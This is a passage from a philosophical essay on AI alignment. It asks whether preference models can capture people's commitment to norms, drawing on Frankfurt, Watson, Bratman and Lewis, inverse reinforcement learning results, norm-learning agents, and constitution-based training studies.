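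Cohen's other example was a member of the Mafia who values himself as a man of strength and honour, reflects on his code, and endorses it. If endorsement creates obligations, he has an obligation to kill when the code requires it. Korsgaard accepted that such a man's obligations are in some sense real, but thought that if he reflected further, he would find that he ought to give up the role. She argued that people cannot value themselves as nurses or mafiosi without valuing their humanity, meaning their capacity to reflect and act for reasons, and that anyone who values their own humanity must also value other people's.

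The preferentist therefore has to choose which part of the theory to use. If particular identities create obligations, the mafioso has duties that he should not have, and a nurse who no longer sees herself as a nurse loses a duty that her patient still expects her to fulfil. If humanity creates obligations, they survive changes in what people want, but only because they apply to everyone who can reflect. The preferentist can then keep these obligations only by giving up preferentism about them, because what a person actually prefers no longer determines her most basic duties.

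Many philosophers doubt that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing everyone's. Even if it does, Korsgaard's account seems better at explaining why the nurse would betray herself by telling than why her patient could demand that she keep quiet.

### Recording an obligation without creating it

A more modest response separates representing an obligation from grounding it. A ledger represents a debt, but the loan grounds it by making it true that someone owes the money. Similarly, a model of the nurse can represent what she thinks she owes and how this affects her behaviour, without implying that she owes it because of her preferences. The original reply was only that a complete model *contains* people's commitments, so it may need only representation.

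Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people rank propositions, shows how this could work. Let O stand for "I owe the patient silence" and p for the probability the nurse gives to O. The desirability of telling her brother is then:

des(tell) = p · des(tell and O) + (1 − p) · des(tell and not O)

Suppose that telling him is worth 6 to her if she doesn't owe the patient silence and −4 if she does, and that keeping quiet is worth 0. If she is 90% sure that she owes it, telling has a desirability of 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 6 = −3, so she stays silent. Then a colleague mentions that the patient seems to have signed a release. If her confidence that she owes silence falls to 10%, telling has a desirability of 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 6 = 5, and she tells him. The model also predicts that she will check the patient's file before she decides, which a nurse who merely dislikes telling secrets would not do.

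In this example, the values −4, 0 and 6 stay the same throughout. The nurse acts differently because her belief about what she owes has changed. A preferentist can include this belief, since decision theorists always combine preferences with beliefs. But then the conclusion of the reply has to be that a complete model of a person's preferences *and of her beliefs about her obligations* contains her commitment to norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept that, because they never objected to models that represent norms alongside preferences.

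A record of what people believe binds them will also include their mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who devotes herself to serving her husband because she believes that this is a woman's proper role. Hill argued that people like her misunderstand their own rights or care too little about them. A model that accurately recorded her beliefs would include a duty of service that she doesn't have. The same kind of model would leave out the nurse's duty of confidentiality, which she has calmly rejected but, on the ordinary view, still has.

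This response therefore lets preferentists keep the claim that they can represent commitment as an attitude, but they must add normative beliefs to the model and concede the collapse objection about obligation. The concession doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the nurse's behaviour. But if the nurse asks whether she may tell her brother, the model can't provide an answer, because she already knows what she believes and wants to know whether it is true.

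## Why should a second-order preference outrank a first-order one?

The nurse's recorded preferences conflict, because she wants to tell her brother and also wants not to act on that wish. A preferentist who treats the record as evidence of commitment has to explain why the second-order preference represents her commitment, while the wish to tell is only something she has to cope with. Without that explanation, the record shows only that her preferences conflict.

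### Frankfurt's three addicts

The usual argument for ranking second-order preferences above first-order ones starts from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt wanted to explain what makes someone a person and what it is to have free will. He wrote that many animals have first-order desires to do one thing or another, but only human beings seem to want to have different desires. Frankfurt (2005) described this as an ability to observe our own feelings as if from a distance, approve or disapprove of them, and want to stay as we are or to change.

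In Frankfurt's terms, a person's will is the desire that moves her to act, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be her will. Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagined a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The physician has no wish to take the drug, and might make sure, before the craving starts, that he can't get any.

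Frankfurt then compared three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug:

- The *unwilling addict* wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, and he fights his craving without success.
- The *wanton addict* may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them he acts on. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants the will he has.
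- The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it.

The unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain by forming a second-order volition, which makes that desire more truly his own than the craving. He can therefore sensibly say he takes the drug against his will, even though he takes it because he wants it. The willing addict could not abstain either, but Frankfurt thought he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

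If the nurse blurted out the secret after a few drinks, she could similarly say that telling her brother satisfied one of her desires, but not the one she wanted to act on. Frankfurt's account also appears to use only preferences. He wrote in a footnote that second-order volitions "express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences". A person need not form them from a moral point of view, and may even form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. This keeps the account within preferentism, but makes it hard to see why a capricious volition should outrank a lifelong desire.

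### One more desire

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires. Including them in a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them priority. A person might not care which of her second-order desires she acts on, and would then be a wanton about those desires.

Suppose the nurse's wish to tell has a strength of 6 and her wish not to act on it has a strength of 4. If only strength counts, the stronger wish prevails and she tells. She stays silent only if higher-order wishes take priority over lower-order ones, and neither wish contains that rule. She may have a third-order wish, with a strength of 3, to be someone who follows her second-order wishes. But we can also ask why that wish should count for more than its strength, and the same question arises at every higher level.

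Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He accepted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but thought a person could end it without being arbitrary. When she identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson found this reply either lame or self-defeating. If being decisive only means refusing to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. But if commitment gives a desire its authority, the hierarchy is unnecessary, because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action.

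Watson's alternative was to distinguish valuing something from desiring it. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither places any value on what they want, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. A utility function fitted to the squash player's behaviour would not capture this distinction, because if he ever hit his opponent, the function would have to treat the injury as something he valued.

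On this view, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which desire they want to act on. The nurse wants her desire for silence to prevail because she judges that silence is better, so her second-order volition is a by-product of a first-order judgement.

A preferentist could adopt much of this. Watson's valuing ranks options by their worth, so it is close to the overall judgement that "preference" already refers to in the reply. The preferentist could give up the claim that higher-order preferences have special authority and say that the nurse's overall judgement represents her. The preferentist would then need to say when someone is making such a judgement and when a craving is influencing what they say. Watson identified a person's values with the principles and ends that they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making for a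 good and defensible life. An observer can record what the nurse calls defensible without judging whether it is, but needs a standard for deciding when she is free of self-deception.

### Wholeheartedness and policies

Frankfurt returned to the regress in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compared a decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the answer, check the check, and so on forever. If she stops because she is confident that further checks would give the same result, her stopping point is not arbitrary. In the same way, a person is wholehearted about a desire if she endorses it without reservation and believes that more reflection would not change her mind.

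The comparison with checking a sum brings in a standard that the theory had avoided. Further checks of a sum tend to agree because the sum has a correct answer. If further reflection would confirm the nurse's second-order preference because silence really is better, the preference gets its authority from that fact. If further reflection would only produce more preferences on the same side, her confidence is a prediction about her own psychology, and a dogmatic person could predict the same about himself just as accurately.

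T. M. Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's later articles concern relations among a person's higher-order attitudes, since having the will she wants now depends on identifying wholeheartedly with some of these attitudes and not others. Frankfurt eventually required that she be satisfied with her higher-order desire. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), this means that she has no aversion to it at any still higher level. The condition stops the regress because it requires an absence of resistance, not a further desire. It is also purely psychological, so a preferentist can use it.

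The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a person may be satisfied with a desire, in the sense of not resisting it, only because she is depressed or exhausted. After her bad month, the nurse might form a passing wish to stop caring about confidentiality and be too tired to resist it. She would then meet Frankfurt's condition for identifying with that wish.

In "Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency" (2000), Bratman proposed that a person is represented by their self-governing policies. A policy is an intention about a recurring type of situation, like the intention to wear a seat belt on every journey. A self-governing policy is about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. The nurse might have a policy of giving her family's curiosity no weight when she decides what to do with a patient's secret. This resembles Colin's promise to his wife to ignore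 his own interests, except that the nurse makes no promise.

Bratman argued that such policies have authority because of their role in a person's life. When the nurse makes plans and keeps to them, she links what she does this year with what she decided last year, and these links are part of what makes her the same person over time. A passing wish does not have that role, however high its order. Bratman held that the policy settles where she stands, provided it does not conflict with her other self-governing policies.

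The appeal to policies answers Watson better than wholeheartedness does, because a policy differs from a desire in its function as well as its object. But policies are intentions, and intentions, unlike preferences, are not comparative attitudes. A preferentist must either treat intentions as basic alongside preferences, or redescribe policies as preferences over ways of deliberating. She must also accept the requirements that make policies useful, such as not intending two things she knows to be incompatible. These are standards of rational planning, not morality, so someone can meet them while organising her whole life around a cruel or servile policy.

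### Lewis on wanting to want

David Lewis approached second-order desires from the theory of value. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999), he argued that values are, roughly, what we are disposed to value. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, which gives:

x is a value if and only if, under ideal conditions, we would desire to desire x

The unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to want it, so he does not value it. People can also value the wrong things, because the definition refers to what they would want to want under ideal conditions. Lewis described these conditions as the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. To find out whether an unmarried life is a value, for example, we would have to imagine living it in vivid detail and see whether we then wanted to want it.

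Murphy (1999) quotes a related test from the philosopher Peter Railton, in which a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and made no errors about the facts or how to achieve her ends. Murphy also quotes Brandt's test for first-order desires, which counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive clear and repeated reminders of the facts.

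Lewis intended his theory to be naturalistic, reducing facts about value to facts about human psychology, which is what a preferentist wants. But the preferentist still has to explain why imaginative acquaintance matters more than calm, a good education or twenty years' experience. If it matters because people who have it tend to want the right things, she is relying on a standard of rightness. Lewis can answer that his definition captures what we mean by "value", so its conditions come from that concept and need no further support. Critics of preferentism would reply that a bare ranking of preferences lacks this concept.

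Lewis also admitted that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, although it does not quite imply this.

Michael Smith (1989), in the same symposium, specified the conditions differently. He proposed that an act is right if a person would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. One candidate is a principle of limited altruism, which holds that if you can relieve someone's pain, it is desirable, other things being equal, that you do so. This theory does not use second-order desires, and its standard is openly normative. Smith accepted that if no such principles are valid, all claims that an act is right are strictly speaking false, although we might respond by revising our idea of rightness. A preferentist who accepts his conditions can say that preferences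 reveal what is right, but only the preferences of someone who already reasons from true moral principles.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In the examples so far, the higher-order attitude is also the better one. Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* reverses this. Huck, a white boy in the slave-owning American South, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is theft from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to betray his friend and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for his weakness.

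In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), Jonathan Bennett saw the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which Huck had learned from the people around him and sincerely accepted. Huck has a second-order preference to act on his wish to report Jim, but he acts on a first-order feeling instead. If second-order preferences represent the person, Huck's wish to return Jim to slavery represents him, and his loyalty is a lapse like the unwilling addict's.

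Bennett contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who praised his generals in 1943 for staying hard while they carried out mass murder. Bennett thought Himmler felt some pity for his victims but treated it as a weakness to overcome. Wanting to overcome pity is also a second-order preference, and it helped Himmler do something monstrous. Bennett recommended checking moral principles against one's sympathies, but he accepted that principles should sometimes win because feelings can also be blind or partial.

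The philosopher Nomy Arpaly goes further in defending Huck in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argues that his months with Jim led him to see Jim as a fellow human being, although he never puts this into words. His reluctance to betray Jim therefore responds to the fact that makes betrayal wrong, and he deserves credit for it. On her view, an attitude gains its standing from the reasons it responds to, whether it is first-order or second-order.

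A defender of Frankfurt can point to a later scene, in which Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, thinks about his friendship with Jim, and tears the letter up, resolving to help him even if he goes to hell for it. Huck still believes he is doing wrong, but Frankfurt never required second-order volitions to follow moral beliefs, so by then Huck may well identify with his loyalty. Watson's account has more trouble with this scene, since Huck seems to embrace a choice he judges to be wrong. Watson conceded in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987) that people can fully embrace an act they don't think best. The earlier scene on the raft remains a difficulty for both accounts, because at that point Huck has embraced only the norm he fails to follow.

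Perhaps second-order desires seemed authoritative only because philosophers chose convenient examples. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. But if Sandra instead feels an aversion to heroin, and wishes she could lose it to fit in with friends who use it, people tend to count the aversion as part of her true self even though she rejects it. Knobe reports research in experimental philosophy that explains this by finding that people tend to locate the true self in whichever desire draws someone towards what is good. In a neutral case, where Sandra keeps reading about one subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another, he says most people see the unreflective desire as more truly hers.

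Findings about what people call the "true self" cannot show which preference has authority, but they weaken the argument from the unwilling addict, because most of us already think he would be better off without the drug.

### Endorsing an oppressive norm

Huck at least has a feeling that conflicts with the norm, but someone who has fully internalised an oppressive norm may have no such feeling. Watson's distinction helps with people who have absorbed a norm without believing in it. A woman might feel guilty at the thought of divorce because of her upbringing, although she sees no reason to stay married and judges, on reflection, that leaving is permissible. Watson counted attitudes like her guilt as products of acculturation, not values, even though people express them in moral language.

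Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is different because she agrees with the norm. She wants to serve her husband, she wants to be a woman who wants that, and she would calmly defend the arrangement as right. Some feminist philosophers conclude that autonomy cannot depend on structure alone. Natalie Stoljar argued in "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000) that if preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous, the explanation has to refer to the content of those norms. The table shows which side each account supports in these two cases.

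| What has authority | Huck on the raft | The Deferential Wife |
|---|---|---|
| A second-order volition | Reporting Jim | Deferring |
| A cool judgement of what is best | Reporting Jim | Deferring |
| A self-governing policy | Reporting Jim, if he has a policy of obeying his conscience | Deferring |
| What the person would want to want after imagining it fully | Probably protecting Jim | Depends on how an equal marriage would strike her |
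| What the person would want after reasoning from valid principles | Protecting Jim, if the altruism principle is valid | Depends on which principles are valid |

The accounts in the top three rows rely on a person's current attitudes, so they give a bad norm priority whenever she endorses it. The accounts in the bottom two rows can count her as mistaken, but only because they use the preferences an improved version of her would have. Imaginative acquaintance would probably change Huck's mind, since he already feels for Jim, but it might not change the mind of a slave-owner who can picture the suffering perfectly well and doesn't care.

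### The charge of imported norms

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues object to improved versions of this kind. They think every repair brings in outside concepts, such as human flourishing and authenticity. They argue that philosophers who "launder" preferences to remove errors and bias need such concepts because a ranking that puts career before relationships looks the same whether the person is ambitious or giving in to pressure.

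They add that the repairs only let a modeller exclude obviously distorted preferences, which gives no information about shared values or how to reason in a new situation. This is a fair criticism of laundering but not of second-order preferences, which can favour a desire the person does not have at all. Frankfurt's physician wants to have a craving he lacks, and a selfish man may want to start caring about his neighbours.

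Another objection concerns how to find out what people prefer. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so an interviewer who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already understand integrity well enough to ask about, say, keeping a promise under pressure. But the theory used to choose the questions need not determine the answers. Doctors need a theory of disease to decide which tests to run, and the results can still surprise them. The danger is instead that an interviewer who has never thought about confidentiality will not ask the nurse about it.

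Edelman and colleagues also argue that a preference model treats a society's rejection of slavery as an arbitrary shift rather than moral progress. Second-order preferences offer a partial answer. If a slave-owner wished to lose his contempt for the people he enslaved, and eventually did, he improved by his own standards. The answer is only partial because a slave-owner who wished to lose his pity, and did, would also have improved by his own standards.

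### Can people's own preferences decide?

Preferentists can still deny that the corrections have to come from outside a person's preferences. Franklin and colleagues did so by treating the requirement of calm, informed reflection as one more meta-preference. On that approach, the nurse's own preferences determine which of her preferences count.

Using a person's preferences to choose the rule sounds circular, because we must first know which preferences to use. If we use all of them, the addict's craving helps to decide whether cravings count, and if we use only those the rule approves, the rule is judged by preferences it selected itself. Call a rule *stable* for a person if the preferences it selects favour it over its rivals. This test is still informative, because some rules fail it. If someone is choosing between counting only the preferences she has when calm and counting only those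 she has when emotional, which rules are stable depends on which preferences she trusts in each state.

| When calm, she trusts | When emotional, she trusts | Stable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Her calm preferences | Her calm preferences | Calm only |
| Her emotional preferences | Her emotional preferences | Emotional only |
| Her calm preferences | Her emotional preferences | Both |
| Her emotional preferences | Her calm preferences | Neither |

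The preferentist's proposal works for people in the top two rows, because their preferences determine which rule applies without relying on anyone else's idea of authenticity. In the bottom row, each rule selects preferences against that rule. Where both rules are stable, a person's preferences can't determine which one applies unless we already assume an answer to that question.

We might break the tie by starting from the standards a person actually has and revising them one at a time. But the result can depend on the order of the revisions. Suppose the Deferential Wife trusts both her husband and her sister, and whichever she consults first will persuade her to stop trusting the other. She may end up committed to deference or to equality, and either way, each revision meets the standards she had when she made it.

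A more cautious preferentist could count only the preferences that every stable rule selects. This leaves some questions open, but the reply never required a complete ranking. However, the rule "count only the preferences my husband approves of" may also be stable for the wife. If the preferentist includes that rule, no preference the husband disapproves of can count. If the preferentist excludes it because it subordinates one person's judgement to another's, that exclusion relies on a norm of independence that the wife does not share.

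Some philosophers would not be troubled by the lack of an outside standard. In *The Primacy of the Passions*, James Lenman argues that value consists in the order and structure that reflection and deliberation impose on desire, and that we do not perceive it as we perceive the empirical world. If so, it is a mistake to ask whether a person's reflective order is correct from no standpoint at all. The preferentist can draw on this view only if she can distinguish reflection from rationalisation, because someone who adjusts her principles to excuse what she did, as some of the students with the coin seem to have done, also gives her desires a kind of order.

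The critics face a version of the same problem, because one of their tests also relies on the person's own verdict. Edelman and colleagues try to distinguish a real change of values from drift or manipulation, partly by asking whether the person would endorse the change after further reflection and deliberation. Unlike the preferentist, they hold that deliberation should respond to reasons, so someone can deliberate badly even by a method she fully approves of. A preferentist can call the Deferential Wife misinformed or inconsistent, but if she is neither and her preferences remain stable, the preferentist has no other ground for calling her mistaken.

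## Can preference learning recover commitments to norms?

The discussion so far has assumed that the preferentist has a complete record of a person's preferences. An AI system has to build that record from data, mostly choices and comparisons, with a few statements. The preferentist's reply is useful for AI alignment only if a system can learn from such data which norms people are committed to.

### Ten stops at a red light

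The usual choice model makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β · E[U]), with a higher β for more reliable choosers. Suppose a driver reaches a red light on an empty road, where crossing would save her time worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. On one hypothesis, crossing on red costs her 5, so crossing is worth 1 − 5 = −4 overall. On the other, she never crosses on red, whatever she would gain. If β is 1, the first hypothesis predicts:

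P(stop) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.982

The second hypothesis predicts that she stops every time. If an observer sees her stop ten times, the probability of that record is 0.982¹⁰, or about 0.83, under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. The ten stops therefore favour the second by only about 1.2 to 1. It would take about 165 stops to favour it by 20 to 1.

Suppose she is late for something important and crossing is worth 20. On the first hypothesis, crossing is worth 15 overall, so she is almost certain to cross. On the second, she stops. The hypotheses give opposite predictions for this evening, which would test her commitment, but nearly the same predictions for the ordinary evenings that supply most of the data.

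If she had no objection to crossing, the model would give each stop a probability of about 0.27, and ten in a row a probability of about two in a million. The observer can therefore be almost sure that she has some objection, but can't tell whether it is a dislike that a large enough benefit would outweigh or a rule that forbids crossing.

Observing her when more is at stake would help. If she still stops when crossing is worth 20, the observer can rule out the hypothesis that she crosses whenever it is worth more than 5. But a threshold of 50 would still fit, and the observer can always suppose one higher than any temptation she has faced. A single crossing would refute the hypothesis that she never crosses, even if she was distracted or had a dying passenger in the car. A modeller can allow for lapses and exceptions, but must then decide which crossings were lapses.

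### A price or a lapse

Even unlimited data would not settle which crossings were lapses, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a model of a person into a reward function R, which represents what she cares about, and a planner p, which turns what she cares about into a policy π, a complete description of what she does in every situation. They then suppose that an observer already knows π and only has to find the pair that produced it:

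p(R) = π

Any reward function satisfies this equation if we choose a suitable planner. Suppose the driver stops whenever crossing is worth less than 5 and crosses whenever it is worth more. All of the following pairs of planner and reward function fit everything she does or would do at a red light.

| What she cares about | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Saving time, with a price of 5 on crossing | Rationally |
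| Never crossing on red | Rationally until crossing is worth 5, then she gives in to temptation |
| Saving time only | Rationally above 5, and out of habit below it |
| Nothing | By reflex |
| The reverse of the top row | She always picks the option she likes less |

The top two rows describe a driver who trades the rule off against other goods and a driver who is committed to it but weak-willed. Premise 4 of the reply, that commitment consists in preferences, requires the two to differ. Raising the stakes helped when the observer could assume that the driver acted rationally, but it doesn't distinguish these two, because they drive the same way whatever the stakes.

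Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not help to choose the simplest pair that fits the data, as scientists often do with theories. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program that generates any fitting pair needs only a few more instructions to apply p to R and obtain π, and a few more to turn π into a trivial pair, like the driver who cares about nothing and acts by reflex. The trivial pairs are therefore among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

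They also argue, though only informally, that the pair we would find reasonable is more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. The formal results also depend on the choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the reasonable pair. But a preferentist who chose a language for that reason would already have to know which pair was reasonable.

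Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to care about and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about when someone has given in to temptation, so they must share some of these assumptions. Critics of preferentism need them too, because inferring norms from conduct requires assumptions about how people act on norms. The result still weakens the idea that a modeller can collect people's preferences first and make judgements about good reasoning later.

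One possible source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand. She calls whether she wants to win his money or flatter him by losing, but she uses different information in each case. If she wants his money, she looks at her cards and concludes that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter him, she looks at his confident manner and concludes that he will probably win.

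Similarly, a driver who treats the red light as settling the matter, as Raz thought rules do, wouldn't work out how much time she could save by crossing, whereas a driver who weighs breaking the rule against the time saved would have to. An observer who could see which of them made the calculation could tell them apart even if both stopped. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such evidence is useful only if we know what the steps in the person's reasoning stand for, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

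### Asking about preferences and meta-preferences

A preferentist may suggest asking the driver. If she says she is ashamed of crossing and wishes she never did it, she sounds like the weak-willed driver. Her answer is also behaviour, so the non-identifiability result applies to it too, but the assumption needed to interpret it, that people usually mean what they say about themselves, is fairly modest.

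Stuart Armstrong, who helped establish that result, based a research programme on assumptions of this kind in "Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function" (2019). It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within her own mental models. The driver might picture herself waiting at an empty junction, then driving through it, and feel that the second is worse. A system would collect many such comparisons, put them on a common scale, weight them, and combine them into one utility function. Her meta-preferences would help to determine how the comparisons are weighted and combined. If she disowned her impatience, for example, it would count for less.

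Armstrong's programme comes close to a plan for implementing the reply, because it gives second-order preferences a specific role. It can also represent the driver as committed but weak-willed, since her wish never to cross can influence the utility function even if she doesn't always act on it. Armstrong aimed for an adequate result and did not claim that there is a uniquely correct one. The programme needs a default method for when a person's meta-preferences conflict or don't cover a case, and that default cannot come from those meta-preferences.

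The output is still a single utility function. If the driver thinks she owes it to other road users to stop, the procedure can record how bad she thinks crossing would be. But after the weighting, that number could equally have come from a strong dislike of crossing.

Questions can also change the attitudes they are supposed to measure. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often form preferences on the spot, partly from the wording of the question and the alternatives offered. In one experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described its results in terms of survival than when they described the same results in terms of deaths. People's rankings also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options or put a price on each. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting preferences influences how they form.

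This is a particular problem for meta-preferences, because many people have never considered which of their desires they want to act on. Asking the driver whether she wishes she were less impatient may prompt her to form that wish. This may do no harm if she would keep the wish after thinking about it, and a conversation that helps her work out what she thinks might even be better evidence than a quick answer. But the interviewer then shares responsibility for the result, and two interviewers could leave her with different commitments.

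### Inferring rules from conduct

A system can look for rules that explain why people pass up things they want, instead of asking them what they prefer. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry took this approach in "Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2020). Their method assumes that the person's goal is known and looks for the constraints that make her conduct most probable. In the red-light example, given how much the driver values her time, ten stops would be very improbable without a constraint and unsurprising with one. However, a constraint explains the stops better than a penalty of 5 by only the same ratio of 1.2 to 1, so the method detects a rule easily but cannot show from these data that the rule is absolute.

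Other people's behaviour provides more evidence. If hundreds of drivers with different destinations all stop at red lights, a shared rule explains this better than hundreds of separate dislikes. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that reason this way. Tan (full name Tan Zhi-Xuan) is also the first author of the critique of preferentism by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

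The agents live in a world with apple orchards, a river that gets polluted, and a territory for each agent. They gain reward by eating apples, and the apples regrow more slowly when the river is dirty. Possible norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river when more than 30% of it is polluted. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly comply with it while pursuing their own interests. In simplified form, it then acts to maximise:

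R′ = R − Σ P(v) · C(v) · v(h)

R is the agent's ordinary reward, and the sum covers all the candidate norms v. P(v) is the probability the agent gives to norm v being in force, C(v) is the penalty it attaches to violating that norm, and v(h) is 1 if its conduct h violates the norm and 0 otherwise. An agent that is 90% sure of a norm and attaches a penalty of 10 to violating it will therefore take the forbidden apples only if they are worth more than 9.

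In one experiment, a new agent watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It started with 68 candidate norms and a low prior belief in each. After 300 steps, averaged over 13 runs, it was at least 95% confident in 83% of the norms that were in force, but only 32% of the norms it was this confident in were in force. As the experiment went on, it accepted more of the real norms and more false ones.

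The mistakes resemble ones a newcomer to a society might make. The river was never more than 55% polluted, so the newcomer never saw the others move in those conditions and inferred that doing so was forbidden. One real obligation required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples, but a farmer had to catch a cleaner first and often failed. The newcomer's final confidence in that obligation averaged only 0.4. Oldenburg and Tan remark that many human obligations are hard to fulfil, yet we still take them to be in force. A learner that infers norms from compliance will tend to miss those that people sincerely accept but often break.

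This approach doesn't recover the commitments to norms that the reply depends on. P(v) is a belief about whether a norm is in force, not about whether anyone wants it to be. The learner could have inferred the norm that kept Saudi wives at home without discovering that most of the husbands disagreed with it. The experimenters also set each agent's violation costs, so the motive to comply didn't come from the data. If those costs were zero, an agent could know every norm in its society and have no reason of its own to obey any.

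The structure of the model still matters for learning. In an online discussion about whether reward functions can capture human motivation, Tan accepted that a reward function can express almost anything if the description of the situation is rich enough. But she worried that a system trained by trial and error would be unlikely to learn the concept of a promise in a way that carries over to new cases, unless its designers biased it towards suitable structures. She suggested formulas of temporal logic, which can express that something must hold until something else happens, as in "I owe you a lift until I give it or you release me". A system that has learned only that people dislike breaking certain promises might not respond correctly to a promise made in unfamiliar words.

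A preferentist can use temporal formulas in a reward function. Tan anticipated this and said that the word "reward" would then no longer have its usual meaning. That objection is about terminology, but the point about learning still holds, because even if a model can represent a commitment, training will not necessarily produce a good representation of one.

### Annotators and principles

Annotators' judgements in RLHF are often better evidence about norms than ordinary choices, because annotators apply a standard. An annotator might be curious how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door and still mark an explanation as harmful. If she does her job well, her comparisons reflect what the standard requires of the model, not her curiosity.

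So "preference learning" can recover the content of a norm without recovering anyone's preference over norms. An annotator may think the standard is too strict and apply it only because the developer pays her to. Her comparisons would be the same if she thought it was exactly right. This helps explain why RLHF works as well as it does, but it gives the preferentist little support, since the norm was already in the annotator's instructions.

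A learner can also try to recover the standard in words. Arduin Findeis, Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, in "Inverse Constitutional AI" (2025), had a language model propose principles that might explain a set of comparisons, and kept those that best predicted the annotators' verdicts. This makes it easier for people to inspect what training on the data would reward. But several lists of principles might predict the same verdicts, and a principle such as "prefer the longer answer" may predict them well even though no annotator would defend it.

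A more direct method is to ask people which principles an AI system should follow. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues did this in "Collective Constitutional AI" (2024), a project by the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 American adults voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements with broad support across groups with different opinions, turned them into a constitution, and trained a language model to follow it.

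They compared this model with one trained on a constitution Anthropic had written. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, performed about as well on language and mathematics, and was about as helpful and harmless. The process left out rules that divided people, including one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare and another that gave priority to marginalised communities.

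A vote that "the AI should" do something is a preference over norms, and here it helps determine what a system does, which supports the first premise of the reply. But the rules bind the chatbot, not the voters. Someone may vote for a rule against helping people harass others and then ask the chatbot to help her harass a former colleague. Her vote is evidence of how she wants the system to treat people in general, but only weak evidence of whether she accepts the rule as a limit on herself.

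Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, in "What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" (2024), asked people for something closer to their reasons. They used three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond, and tried to identify each person's values, meaning what they thought it wise to pay attention to in such a situation. Participants then read about people who had moved from one value to another and judged whether they had become wiser. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph", in which arrows point from each value to the ones people consider wiser in that context.

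In the study, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought that the graph was fair, even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the process, so they don't show that a system trained on such a graph would give better advice. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly, although the researchers gave no one's answers extra weight.

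All three researchers later became core contributors to the critique of preferentism by Edelman and colleagues. A preferentist might still argue that the moral graph supports her view, since "wiser than" produces a ranking, and a person who ranks one value above another often has a second-order preference to act on the higher-ranked one. But the participants were judging what would be an improvement for anyone in that situation. Someone can think that a patient parent is wiser than a strict one without wanting to become more patient. The answers are closer to the moral judgements in Sen's meta-rankings than to the wish of Jeffrey's smoker to want something else.

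### Written constitutions and specifications

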